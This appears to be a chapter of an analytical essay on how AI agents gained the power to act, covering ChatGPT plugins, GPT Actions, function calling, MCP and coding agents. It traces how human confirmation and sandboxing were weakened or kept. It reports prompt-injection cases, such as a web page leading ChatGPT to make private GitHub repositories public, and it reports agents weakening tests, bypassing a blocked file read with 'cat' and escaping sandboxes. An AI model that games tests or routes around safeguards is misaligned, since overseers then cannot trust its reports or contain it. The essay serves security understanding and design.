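To enter OpenAI's plugin store, a plugin had to get the user's confirmation before taking an action, according to review criteria quoted in a reply in Dariel's forum thread *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*. The criteria cite Zapier as the example to follow. Plugins that took actions also had to use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in a person's account on another service without learning the password.

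Rehberger then checked whether OpenAI was enforcing the rule. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that 51 of the store's 445 approved plugins used OAuth, so they probably had delegated access to somebody's account. Rehberger tested only a few of these and found more that were vulnerable. Depending on the plugin, an attacker could read personal data, steal secrets or run code on a remote machine. OpenAI had therefore approved at least some plugins that broke its own rule, though the number of vulnerable plugins among the 51 is unknown.

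One was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. In Rehberger's demonstration, a web page caused ChatGPT to make all of a user's private projects public. Rehberger had written to OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no response. Some plugin developers did not answer either, and some of the web addresses they had given no longer worked.

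OpenAI removed the Chat with Code plugin after an incident that apparently involved no attacker. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had unexpectedly created an entry in a GitHub project's issue list. According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, OpenAI took the plugin down a few hours after the topic reached the front page of the forum Hacker News, because the plugin did not ask for confirmation. Other plugins remained vulnerable.

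The rule also had a gap that better enforcement would not have closed. It covered actions, which people usually take to mean changes, but Rehberger noted that requests that only read data were dangerous too. The email demonstration, for example, changed nothing in the user's mailbox, but ChatGPT could pass on what it had read in several ways.

### The "consequential" flag

The original plugins did not last long. Users could not start new conversations with them from March 19, 2024, and existing conversations ended on April 9, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and tools, replaced them. A custom GPT could call outside services through "Actions", which worked much like plugins. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) describes how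 the software loaded a GPT's manifest and the specifications of its Actions into the model's context.

ChatGPT itself now showed an approval prompt, where the user could allow or refuse a specific action before it ran. Developers no longer had to build this confirmation step, but they could influence it through the `x-openai-isConsequential` line in the API description. OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking and paying for a hotel room.

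| Value of the flag | Type of request | What ChatGPT did |
|---|---|---|
| True | Any | Asked every time, with no "always allow" button |
| False | Any | Offered an "always allow" button |
| Not set | GET | Treated it as false |
| Not set | Any other | Treated it as true |

These defaults are a sensible first guess, but the type of request is a poor measure of how much harm an action can do. A service would ordinarily use GET to let a program read private messages, and by default the user could permit that once and never be asked again. But some POST requests are harmless. In the forum thread *How to stop custom GPT displaying Confirm+Deny buttons?*, one developer had a POST request that took a date, time and place and returned the positions of the planets. Asking the user to approve this every time protected nobody, so the developer was right to set the flag to false.

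Developers should arguably set the flag because they usually know best what a request does, but they also have an incentive to avoid confirmation prompts, which make their products more annoying to use. In *How to Disable Confirmation Requirement for External Service Calls in Custom GPT*, people complained that the prompts made voice conversations unusable because the user had to stop talking and press a button. One of them found the flag, set it to false for a POST request and reported that it worked. Others called this a great update and a "game changer". The thread about the buttons also included a recommendation to add this setting to every action.

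The developer of a GPT called Drifting Bottle Messenger also set the flag to false, to "bypass the confirm button", as they wrote in *GPTs Actions POST API always failed*. Judging by the GPT's name, the request probably sent someone a message, and it is less obvious that this should happen without the user's confirmation.

According to OpenAI's documentation, a value of false let the developer offer standing permission, but the prompt remained until the user pressed "always allow". When one developer asked in *Always allow button not displayed* for a single permission covering a whole session, a reply said that user safety "absolutely trumps convenience for GPT builders". But during one fault that left some GPTs stuck waiting for confirmation, OpenAI suggested that users set them to "Always allow" to get them working again.

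Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, uses the same flag, and in 2025 Microsoft's documentation gave it the same meaning as OpenAI's. By April 2026, Microsoft had changed this. A user now approves a plugin the first time Copilot uses it, and after that, requests that fetch data need no confirmation. Other requests still bring up a prompt showing the data to be sent, unless the developer sets the flag to false. Microsoft advises developers to set it to true for anything with side effects outside Copilot, but its own example of turning the prompt off is a request that creates a reminder, which is a small side effect.

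### App permissions in 2026

OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs, and the standard retirement date for companies on its Enterprise plan is December 11, 2026. Their replacement is called a plugin, which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* defines as a package that can contain instructions for a task, connections to outside services, or both. The connections, called apps, do roughly what plugins did in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Configuring actions in GPTs*, custom Actions do not move to the new system automatically, so their developers have to set up replacements.

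Since June 2026, users have been able to choose when ChatGPT asks for permission to use an app, as OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* records. The choices have changed names since then, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four:

- *Always ask* brings up a prompt before ChatGPT reads anything or changes anything.
- *Allow read actions* lets it read freely and asks before changes.
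- *Allow low-risk actions* approves whatever ChatGPT treats as low-risk. It may ask about riskier actions or refuse them.
- *Allow all actions* lets it do anything the app supports without further prompts. OpenAI labels this as carrying elevated risk and offers it only for some individual apps and accounts, not as a general setting.

*Allow low-risk actions* applies unless another setting overrides it, so ChatGPT's software normally first assesses whether an action is risky enough to need human review. This is a more sensible test than whether the request is a GET or a POST. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need review include sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing sensitive personal information, the last of which covers the email demonstration. But the user now depends on the software to recognize such actions. Developers still have some influence because they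 write the definitions the model uses to understand what each tool does. OpenAI tells them that clear and accurate definitions make a plugin safer.

Employers can relax the rule that ChatGPT must ask for confirmation before it changes anything in an outside service. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states this rule, but two pages later it explains that administrators can have ChatGPT ask only before important actions, or allow it broader use of apps subject to OpenAI's safety protections. In July 2026, OpenAI still called the most permissive option for administrators "Never ask".

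Reading and choice, the first two of the six checks, now depend on these settings. When ChatGPT asks for approval, it shows a card that describes the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline or allow it once. The card may be easier to judge than a terminal command, though people may not read it. When ChatGPT doesn't ask, the action goes ahead without the user seeing it first, even if the user has left the room.

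Access is better controlled than it was in 2023. OpenAI keeps the credentials for connected accounts out of the model's input, which makes them much harder to steal through injected text. Administrators can also restrict the details of a tool call, for example by letting ChatGPT send email only to addresses within the company. Such limits work even if nobody is paying attention. But the user no longer grants access one command at a time. An app stays connected until somebody disconnects it, and stricter permission settings only make ChatGPT ask more often before using the access it already has.

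The input check has become even weaker. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start automatically when a new email arrives in Gmail or somebody posts in a Slack channel. In 2023, the user had to open the attacker's web page. Now, if a user has set up a task for incoming email, a stranger can send text to the model and start it working by emailing the user. The task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval. Otherwise it can run at any hour without waiting for anyone to type.

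It has also become harder to say who is responsible for an action. If ChatGPT changes a file under a standing permission, the user allowed that kind of action, a developer described the tool, and ChatGPT classified this use of it as low-risk. OpenAI avoids the problem for plugins that can trade assets, where money is most directly at stake. A saved permission never covers a trade, so the customer has to confirm each one in a step that the financial provider controls. Zapier made a similar arrangement for email after Rehberger's demonstration.

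## Function calling: the model's output becomes a command to a program

The plugins of 2023 worked only inside ChatGPT, where OpenAI ran the software that sent their requests. Programmers who wanted a model to act from their own software used the cruder method of asking it to write commands in a fixed format, searching each reply for that format, and running whatever they found.

### Searching the reply for commands

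In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) described a pattern that other programmers soon copied. They gave PaLM, a large Google language model, a few worked examples in which thoughts, actions and observations alternate. A thought is a note in ordinary language that changes nothing outside the text. An action is a command, such as `search[entity]`, which returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or `lookup[string]`, which returned the next sentence on that page containing the string. The program ran each command and added the result to the model's input as an observation, until the model wrote `finish[answer]` or reached the step limit.

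Looking things up had a small and mixed effect on accuracy. The model was right 60.9% of the time when it checked factual claims with lookups, against 56.3% when it only reasoned. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, it was right 27.4% of the time with lookups and 29.4% without. The researchers read 50 wrong answers to these questions from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without lookups and none of the failures with them. But 23% of the failures with lookups came from searches that found nothing useful, and the model often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. These mistakes did no harm beyond a wrong answer, because the commands could only read Wikipedia or end the task.

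On March 17, 2023, six days before OpenAI announced plugins, Willison's *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs* showed that the pattern needed only a few dozen lines of code. Willison opened with a popular nightmare, in which someone gives an AI tools and it breaks free of its constraints, then wrote, "Let's do that now!" The program told GPT-3.5 to write lines such as `Action: wikipedia: England`, ran the first such line in each reply and sent back the result, for up to five rounds. This is more or less the "master" program that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011.

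Because commands and results were all text, the model could mistakenly write the program's part as well as its own. In one of Willison's examples, the program returned a search result as an "Observation", and the model then wrote a second "Observation" itself. The calculator could also do more than arithmetic. It passed the model's text to Python's `eval` function, which evaluates any Python expression, including one that deletes files. Willison described the code as not very robust.

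### Auto-GPT and the "continuous" mode

Auto-GPT, an open-source program from the spring of 2023, used the same kind of loop with a much wider range of actions. The user typed a goal, and GPT-4 worked toward it by searching the web, visiting websites, and reading and writing files.

In the earliest version of Auto-GPT, the user had to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action before the program would continue. The user no longer had to copy anything, but could still read each command and refuse it. Both checks had been part of running commands by copy and paste. In Auto-GPT they existed because a programmer had written a few lines of code to request approval, and other code could skip that step.

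Starting Auto-GPT with `--continuous` let it run without any authorization. The instructions called this mode potentially dangerous and advised against it, warning that the AI might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise". They also recommended using a virtual machine, a simulated computer that protects the real one from damage, for tasks that needed high security.

Auto-GPT version 0.2.2, released soon afterward, added a middle course. According to its instructions, entering `y` authorized one command, and `y -N` authorized the next *N*. Someone who typed `y -10` was therefore approving several commands that the model had not written yet, based on how it had behaved so far rather than on what it was about to do. Later documentation for AutoGPT kept the warning about continuous mode and described two limits that worked without anyone watching. Users could cap the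 number of continuous steps, and by default the agent could only reach files in its own workspace folder.

### One email, message by message

OpenAI gave developers a more dependable method on June 13, 2023. *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) introduced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned (trained further on examples) to recognize when a request called for one of the developer's functions and to reply with arguments in the right form for that function. Willison (2023) described this the same day as effectively the ReAct pattern, with models trained to carry it out.

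One of OpenAI's examples was the request "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday", which the model would convert into a call to a function named `send_email`. Suppose a developer has built an assistant with this function, and the user includes Anya's address in the request. The trace below uses the current message format from *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for developers. The field names were different in 2023, but the steps were the same.

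The developer first writes a definition of the function in JSON Schema, a standard way to describe which fields a piece of data must have and what type each one is:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Sends an email from the user's account.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string", "description": "Email address" },
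      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "body"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The definition contains no code for sending email. That code stays in the developer's application, and the model never sees it.

The application's first message to OpenAI contains the user's request and this definition. OpenAI's software inserts the definition into the model's input, in a syntax the model learned in training. By default, the model can then answer in ordinary text or call one or more functions. If the user left out the address, for example, the model might answer in text to ask for it.

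The second message is the model's reply:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_123",
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": "{\"to\": \"anya@example.com\", \"body\": \"Hi Anya, would you like to get coffee next Friday?\"}"
}
```

At this point nobody has sent anything. The reply is text on the developer's computer, much as `apt-get install` was text in the user's chat window, but now a program is set up to read it.

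The application's code extracts the two arguments and runs its own `send_email` function with them. It then sends the third message, which returns the result to the model under the same identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_123",
  "output": "Email sent."
}
```

The model receives this along with everything that came before, and it can either make another call or write a final answer. Here it would probably write that it has emailed Anya. Its only evidence is the string "Email sent." If the developer's code returned that string without sending anything, the model would most likely write the same answer.

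### Two versions of the same program

A developer could handle the model's reply like this:

```
call   = reply.function_call
args   = parse(call.arguments)
result = send_email(args.to, args.body)
send_to_model(call.call_id, result)
```

or like this:

```
call   = reply.function_call
args   = parse(call.arguments)
show_user(args.to, args.body)
if user_approves():
    result = send_email(args.to, args.body)
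else:
    result = "The user declined to send this email."
send_to_model(call.call_id, result)
```

Both programs use the same model, function definition and user request. The first sends the email before the user has seen it, while the second lets the user read the address and text and decline to send it. OpenAI's servers receive the same kind of message either way, so the API does not require the developer to use the second version.

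OpenAI wrote in a late 2024 edition of its guide that the model "never actually executes functions itself". It only suggests calls, and the developer decides how the application handles them. Function calling in this way resembles Karnofsky's tool AI, which calculates and displays but does not execute. However, Karnofsky expected a person to look at the display, while in function calling the output goes to a program and a person sees it only if the developer has arranged that.

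OpenAI's announcement advised developers to rely only on information from trusted tools and to have the user confirm anything that would affect the outside world, such as a purchase, an online post or an email. It mentioned a proof of concept in which a tool's output had contained instructions for a model to do something unintended, the sort of attack that Rehberger had demonstrated on plugins the month before.

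The second half of this advice is sound and covers Anya's case exactly. The first half is harder to follow than it seems, because a developer may have good reason to trust the tool that fetches a user's email but not the emails themselves, which can come from anyone who knows the address.

OpenAI only advised developers to add a confirmation step to function calling. It had required one for plugins that took actions and wanted a place in its store, though it enforced the rule badly. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a forum post written shortly after the announcement, listed confirmation among several plugin safeguards that it considered missing from function calling. The others included a review before release, a slow rollout, and a design in which ChatGPT called plugins only in response to a user's prompt. These safeguards had become optional, though the post said they no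 longer existed. Any developer could add a confirmation step in a few lines of code, and developers who wanted a model to act without asking could already do so, as Auto-GPT's continuous mode shows. But the post was right that the decision had moved from one company with a public policy to every developer who used the API.

OpenAI's current guide includes a short sample program for handling function calls, and it has no confirmation step. When the function's name is `send_email`, the program passes the address and text straight to the code that sends the email. OpenAI also tells developers in the guide that when the model calls a function, "you must execute it and return the result". This presumably means only that OpenAI will not run the function for them, and they may still refuse a call. But a beginner who copies the sample will have a program that sends email without asking anyone first.

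### What structured arguments make possible

Function calling also made some protections easier to build. A program can't easily tell whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous, but it can check the `to` field against a list of permitted addresses. It can also limit the number of emails sent per hour, or show the user the address and text in a layout that is easier to judge than a line of terminal code. None of these protections depends on the model behaving well, and the first two work even when the user isn't present.

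The developer can also leave arguments out. The guide advises against making the model fill in anything the code already has. In its example, the user has selected an order from a menu, so the function is `submit_refund()` and the application supplies the order number. OpenAI recommends this to reduce the model's work, but it also limits the model's access. If planted text misled the model into requesting a refund, the request could only concern the order the user had chosen. Similarly, a function called `email_anya(body)` couldn't send the user's secrets to a stranger, though it could still send Anya something embarrassing.

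A definition alone does very little of this. The one above requires `to` to be a string, and an attacker's address is a valid string. Checking that the arguments have the right form is therefore separate from checking that the action is a good idea.

### The loss of an accidental brake

In the older programs, badly written commands often stopped the loop. Willison's program ended the run if a reply contained no line in the expected form, and it stopped with an error if the reply named an action that did not exist. A person then had to work out what had happened before anything else ran. Nobody had intended this, or copying and pasting, as a safety measure.

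How often it happened depends on how reliably the model writes its commands. If each command is usable with probability *q*, and an unusable one stops the program, a job of *n* steps gets to the end without stopping with probability

*q*ⁿ

if the errors are independent. For the 40-step job used earlier to illustrate the cost of copying, a model that gets the form right 95% of the time has only a 13% chance of finishing without an interruption. At 99% the chance is 67%, and at 99.9% it is 96%. These reliabilities are invented, but they show why an apparently small improvement in formatting matters so much to anyone who wants to leave a model running by itself.

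The training in 2023 improved the formatting, but in late 2024 OpenAI's guide still warned that the model would occasionally leave out an argument or give it the wrong type when the schema was complicated. The `strict` option in the definition above, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, constrains the model's output to match the schema. The output may still not match if the software cuts off or filters the reply, or if the model refuses. OpenAI now recommends always turning this option on.

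Developers had also begun to design programs that continued after an error. LangChain, a widely used code library, had its own version of Auto-GPT, which searched the model's reply for a command, as earlier programs had. If the command's arguments were invalid, the program sent the error message to the model as the next observation so that the model could try again. In the failed build, the user had pasted `command not found` into the chat by hand, which gave them a moment to think.

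Stopping at formatting errors was a poor safeguard because it caught malformed commands rather than dangerous ones. It blocked a harmless lookup with a missing colon but allowed a correctly written command to delete a folder. It also didn't stop a model from repeating valid commands, which is presumably why Willison limited the number of rounds. But it had made long unattended runs impractical, and developers who removed it did not automatically replace it with a better one.

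### Many calls from one reply

A single reply can now contain several function calls. Developers can turn this off, but if they leave it on and ask the user to confirm each call, the user may get several confirmation requests at once.

OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a further step. The model writes a short JavaScript program that calls the developer's functions, using loops and conditions, and OpenAI runs it on its own servers. In OpenAI's example, the program looks up a product's stock and demand at the same time, calculates the shortage, and returns all three figures. In larger jobs, this can save the model from reading every intermediate result.

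OpenAI therefore no longer leaves all the execution to others. The arrangement is still fairly cautious. The program runs in an isolated environment without direct network access, and it can affect the outside world only through tools that the developer has enabled. When it reaches one of the developer's own functions, it pauses, and the developer's application runs that function as before. The application can still refuse a call or ask the user about it.

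But the model now plans a series of calls before seeing any of their results, and OpenAI recognizes that this fits badly with approval. It recommends ordinary, direct calls for anything that changes data or needs permission, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". It also tells developers to require approval in the application before high-impact actions, whether the model makes the call directly or through a program it has written. This strengthens the 2023 advice but is still only a recommendation.

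### From one company's functions to a shared protocol

Other companies adopted the same mechanism. Anthropic added it to Claude in 2024 under the name "tool use". The chatbot company Kommunicate compared the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google versions and found that the steps are essentially the same. The developer supplies a schema, receives structured arguments, executes the function and returns the result.

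A developer who wanted an assistant to use a calendar, a database and an email account still had to write a definition and connecting code for each, and the developer of the next assistant had to repeat the work. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), on the Agentic AI Foundation's site, explains the protocol's purpose by describing copy-paste execution as a nuisance in which the user becomes the model's "hands" and a wrong guess by the model can waste hours.

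Under the protocol, whoever runs a service provides a program called a server, which offers a set of tools. The AI application contains a client, which sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, description and schema. The application gives these to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` request with the arguments. The server runs the tool, and the client passes the result back to the model.

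The model uses an MCP tool through function calling. In plain function calling, the same developer usually writes the definition, the function and any confirmation step, whereas with MCP a stranger can write the definition and the function, as with plugins. The application's developer decides whether to ask the user for confirmation.

| | Who describes the tool | Who executes the call | Who decides whether to ask the user first |
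|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin, 2023 | Plugin's developer | Plugin's service, at ChatGPT's request | Plugin's developer, under OpenAI's rules |
| Auto-GPT | Auto-GPT's developers | Auto-GPT, on the user's computer | User, through a setting |
| Function calling | Application's developer | Application | Application's developer |
| MCP | Server's developer | Server, at the application's request | Application's developer; the server can also ask |

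### "SHOULD always be a human in the loop"

The Model Context Protocol's current specification, dated July 28, 2026, covers the approval of tool calls mainly in *Tools* (2026). *Tools* describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them automatically. It then warns that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" and that this person should be able to refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD also make clear which tools the model can use, show when it uses one, and "Present confirmation prompts to the user for operations".

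By a long-standing convention in technical standards, a capitalized MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from if they have a good reason and have considered the consequences. An application that never asks the user anything can therefore still conform to this part of the specification. The same page states that "the protocol itself does not mandate any specific user interaction model".

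The first version of the Model Context Protocol (2024) already contained the sentence about a human in the loop, with the same SHOULD. Later versions have kept the sentence without strengthening the SHOULD to a MUST.

A later list of security measures in the current version recommends that clients ask for confirmation "on sensitive operations", rather than on operations in general. The application has to determine which ones are sensitive. The list also recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call, so that data does not leak by accident or through an attack. This would have helped in Rehberger's demonstration, where the input was a summary of the user's email.

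The page does use MUST for other requirements. Servers MUST validate the inputs to their tools, control access and limit how often clients can call them. Clients MUST treat a tool's annotations, the server developer's optional notes about how the tool behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's approach to the `x-openai-isConsequential` flag, where a developer's own label determined whether ChatGPT could offer an "always allow" button.

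One practical reason to recommend approval rather than require it is that a server can check the format of a date but not whether a person reviewed the request. The `tools/call` request in the specification's example contains the name of a weather tool and the location "New York", and it would look the same whether or not anyone had reviewed it. Requiring approval would also rule out unattended uses, such as a nightly report, some of which are harmless. So the wording seems defensible for a protocol. But an application's use of MCP doesn't show whether a person reviews the agent's actions, so anyone who wants to know has to look at the application.

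Errors are handled similarly. If a tool rejects a call because, for instance, the departure date is in the past, the client SHOULD pass the message to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. LangChain's version of Auto-GPT did this in 2023, before it became the recommended practice.

A server's developer who doesn't want to rely on the application can ask the user through the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July revision describes a new way for a tool to request something in the middle of a call, such as a confirmation or a missing detail. The server returns a request for more input instead of a result, and the client gets an answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. This resembles the confirmation that Zapier added after Rehberger's demonstration, but it is less certain because the answer comes back through the client, and a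 badly designed or malicious client could fill in "accept" without asking the user.

Access has also become easier to grant. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes how a company's administrator can authorize a connection to a service once. Employees then inherit access through their existing groups, and the connection is in place when they first log in. An administrator may well choose more carefully than each employee would. But these employees have not typed a password or picked a tool, so if the application shows confirmation prompts, the first one may also be their first chance to refuse anything.

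## Code execution: from an isolated interpreter to the user's own machine

A harness can check a call to `send_email` before running it, because the function does one thing and its arguments have known meanings. An interpreter, which runs code, is also a single tool, but its argument can be any program. Open Interpreter, an open-source project from 2023, gives the model one function, `exec()`, which takes a programming language and the code to run. The model can use it to edit photos, control a web browser or analyze a large dataset, even if nobody has written a tool for these jobs.

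This flexibility makes models more capable. *Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) cites 2024 research in which models that acted by writing Python had success rates up to 20% higher than models that made function calls in JSON.

Code execution also makes models' actions much harder to restrict. A developer who doesn't want a model to delete files can leave `delete_file` off a list of tools, but an interpreter has no such list. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that preventing deletion by inspecting commands would mean blocking `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and countless alternatives. Even a routine-looking command such as `python3 setup.py` can have different effects at different times, because it runs whatever `setup.py` contains.

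Limits on an interpreter therefore have to come mainly from the environment where the code runs. If the machine has no network connection, no program the model writes can send an email from it.

### OpenAI's Code Interpreter

With Code Interpreter, one of OpenAI's own two plugins from March 2023, ChatGPT wrote Python code and OpenAI ran it on its servers in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts code can reach. OpenAI blocked internet access, capped each session's computing resources and provided only temporary disk space. The session lasted as long as the conversation, up to a time limit, so one program could build on the results of the previous one. Users could upload files and download the results.

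OpenAI compared Code Interpreter to "a very eager junior programmer working at the speed of your fingertips". It was useful for mathematics, data analysis, charts and converting files between formats. Open Interpreter's developers listed Code Interpreter's limits later that year as 100 MB per upload, 120 seconds of running time and a fixed set of packages.

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet of sales figures and asks for a chart. With copy-paste, the user could read the code before running it. Code Interpreter ran the code immediately, so the user could read it only during or after the run. It could also run several programs in the time a user would take to copy one, so copying no longer limited the pace. The user could not refuse a particular program, but could still decide whether to download the result.

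The sandbox kept most of copy-paste's limits on the model's access and input. The code had none of the user's passwords and could reach only the files they had uploaded. If it ruined the spreadsheet, the original was still on the user's computer. The model saw only what the user had supplied and what its own code printed. A stranger could have hidden instructions in the spreadsheet, and the model might have followed them, but its code had no internet access and could not have sent the figures to anyone. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction made the sandbox less useful but called it "the right initial tradeoff".

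### Error messages and retries

An interpreter returns whatever a program prints, including its error messages, so the model can correct a mistake without waiting for a person to paste the error into the chat. An agent could therefore fix the failed build without knowing at the start that the laptop ran Fedora.

Retries make long jobs much more feasible. In the earlier 40-step example, a model that wrote 95% of its commands correctly had only a 13% chance of finishing without an interruption. Now suppose that it can try each step up to three times. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.05³, or one time in 8,000, and the model finishes the whole job with probability

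(1 − 0.05³)⁴⁰ ≈ 99.5%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that has misunderstood a problem tends to repeat its mistake. But even a rather unreliable model can get a lot done if it sees its errors and they do no damage.

However, the loop only corrects mistakes that produce an error, and the insecure signatures in the experiment by Perry and colleagues produced none. A model may also get rid of the error without solving the problem. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind its 2025 coding agent, to run tests repeatedly until they passed, according to its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). But a model can make tests pass by weakening them instead of fixing the program, and Zhong and colleagues found public reports of agents doing this.

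Security restrictions also produce error messages, and a model in a retry loop can treat "permission denied" as just another failed attempt, whereas a person copying commands by hand might stop and ask. If a harness blocks a model from opening a file with its file-reading tool, the model may open the same file with the terminal command `cat`. Zhong and colleagues also found this behavior in several reports. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes Claude models "helpfully" escaping a sandbox to complete a task.

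### Moving onto the user's computer

Open Interpreter's developers released its code on July 14, 2023, according to Song's *Open Interpreter*. They called it a local version of Code Interpreter and presented OpenAI's restrictions as shortcomings that it overcame. It ran on the user's own machine with full internet access, could use any code package, and had no limit on time or file size.

The main protection left was an approval prompt before any code ran, which users could turn off by starting the program with `interpreter -y`. Open Interpreter's safety notice advised those who did to watch the program "like a self-driving car" and be ready to close the terminal. Closing the terminal could stop a long download, but a command like `rm -rf build` can finish before anyone has read it. The notice also suggested running the program in a more isolated environment, such as Google Colab, which would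 have restored some of the restrictions that the project advertised escaping.

Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, is a coding agent that works in the terminal. At launch it could read files freely, but it needed approval to write files, run terminal commands or use the network. Anthropic thought this was workable because the typical user was a developer who could read commands and knew what `rm -rf` did. Anthropic later let a few harmless commands, such as `echo`, run without approval.

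Users could turn off the prompts with the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the setting can have destructive results and that nobody should use it outside an isolated environment. Claude Code had no built-in sandbox at first, so a user who skipped the prompts on an ordinary laptop gave the model roughly their own level of access.

Even with the prompts on, some code could run before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic received three reports of such attacks between mid-2025 and January 2026. In the simplest, a developer downloaded a stranger's project containing a Claude Code settings file that specified a command to run automatically. Claude Code read the file while starting up and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ask first.

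OpenAI launched its own terminal agent, Codex CLI, on April 16, 2025, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI as an Agent* (2025). OpenAI's original instructions described three modes. "Suggest", the default, let Codex read files but required approval for every change and nearly every command. "Auto Edit" also let it change files without approval. "Full Auto" let it run commands without approval too, but with the network off and changes limited to the project folder and temporary files.

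Full Auto was a better idea than Open Interpreter's `-y`, because it replaced the user's approval with limits that worked without supervision. But on Linux those limits did not exist by default. OpenAI recommended that Linux users run Codex inside Docker, a program for creating isolated environments, and supplied a setup script. The summary at the top of the instructions called full auto-approval "safe + secure", so anyone who read only the summary could easily have missed this.

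Codex also had a setting for handling errors in Full Auto. By default it asked the user, and the alternative was `ignore-and-continue`. With this default, OpenAI had in effect deliberately kept a check like the one formatting errors had once provided by accident.

OpenAI suggested on its help page that users run Full Auto for longer tasks "like fixing a broken build" while they went for coffee. With the network off, Full Auto would not have fixed the build in our example, because the missing OpenSSL files had to be downloaded.

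| Agent | Where the code ran | What needed approval by default | What a looser setting did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Interpreter, 2023 | User's computer | All code | `-y` ran everything without asking |
| Claude Code at launch, 2025 | User's computer | File changes, commands and network access | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` removed the prompts |
| Codex CLI, April 2025 | User's computer, with a sandbox on macOS | File changes and most commands | Full Auto removed the prompts but kept the sandbox |
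| Hosted Codex, May 2025 | OpenAI's servers, in a sandbox | Nothing inside the sandbox | From June, users could turn on internet access |

Under Codex CLI's default settings in April 2025, users reviewed nearly every command. By late August, the default was a mode called "Auto", in which Codex could edit files and run commands in the working directory without asking, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox & approvals* (2025). It still needed approval to work outside that directory or use the network.

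In mid-2026, OpenAI recommended Auto for folders under version control, where a program such as Git keeps earlier versions of the files, and read-only access for other folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two ways to turn off the prompts. The option `--ask-for-approval never` keeps Codex in its sandbox, while `--yolo` removes the sandbox as well. OpenAI removed the `--full-auto` option in August 2026, but *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) still lists the defaults as write access to the workspace, no network access, and a prompt before Codex goes beyond these limits.

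Open Interpreter has since adopted the same approach. Its current version is based on Codex and runs commands in a sandbox, according to Real Python's *Open Interpreter*.

### Hosted agents and the internet

Coding agents can also work on a copy of a project on the AI company's servers, as Code Interpreter did with uploaded files. OpenAI launched a hosted version of Codex on May 16, 2025. Each task ran in its own sandbox, and Codex could finish by proposing a pull request, a set of changes for someone to review before adding them to the project. A person still checked the work by reading it, but read the finished result instead of each command.

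A programming project usually needs packages from the internet, so OpenAI divided each task into two phases. First, a setup script with internet access downloads the packages. OpenAI then closes the connection and deletes any passwords and keys the user supplied for setup before the model starts work. The setup script could install the missing OpenSSL files, provided the user knew in advance that the project needed them.

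On June 3, 18 days after launching Codex, OpenAI began letting users give the agent internet access while it worked, according to an update to *Introducing Codex* (2025). Access was off by default, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "complex tradeoffs" in a post quoted by Willison (2025) in *Codex agent internet access*. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, and malware among the risks. It advises users to allow only the necessary domains (website names such as `github.com`) and types of request, and to review the agent's work.

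In October 2025, Anthropic released a hosted version of Claude Code that keeps the user's real GitHub credential outside the sandbox. The agent needs the user's authorization to send its changes to GitHub, so its software uses a restricted substitute. A separate program outside the sandbox checks the request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the project, and then attaches the real credential. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), this offers protection even if an attacker has taken over the code in the sandbox. As with the administrator's password in the failed build, the model cannot access the credential, but here a program rather than the user decides when to use it.

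### How a sandbox limits files and networks

The same article introduced a sandbox for Claude Code on the user's own computer. The sandbox relies on security features of the operating system, Seatbelt on macOS and a program called bubblewrap on Linux. These restrict what a running program can do, regardless of how the command is worded. The limits also apply to any other program the command starts.

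Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building a Rust program, in a project that contains a malicious package. An approval prompt would show only `cargo build`, but during the build the package's script reads the user's SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and changes the user's terminal settings.

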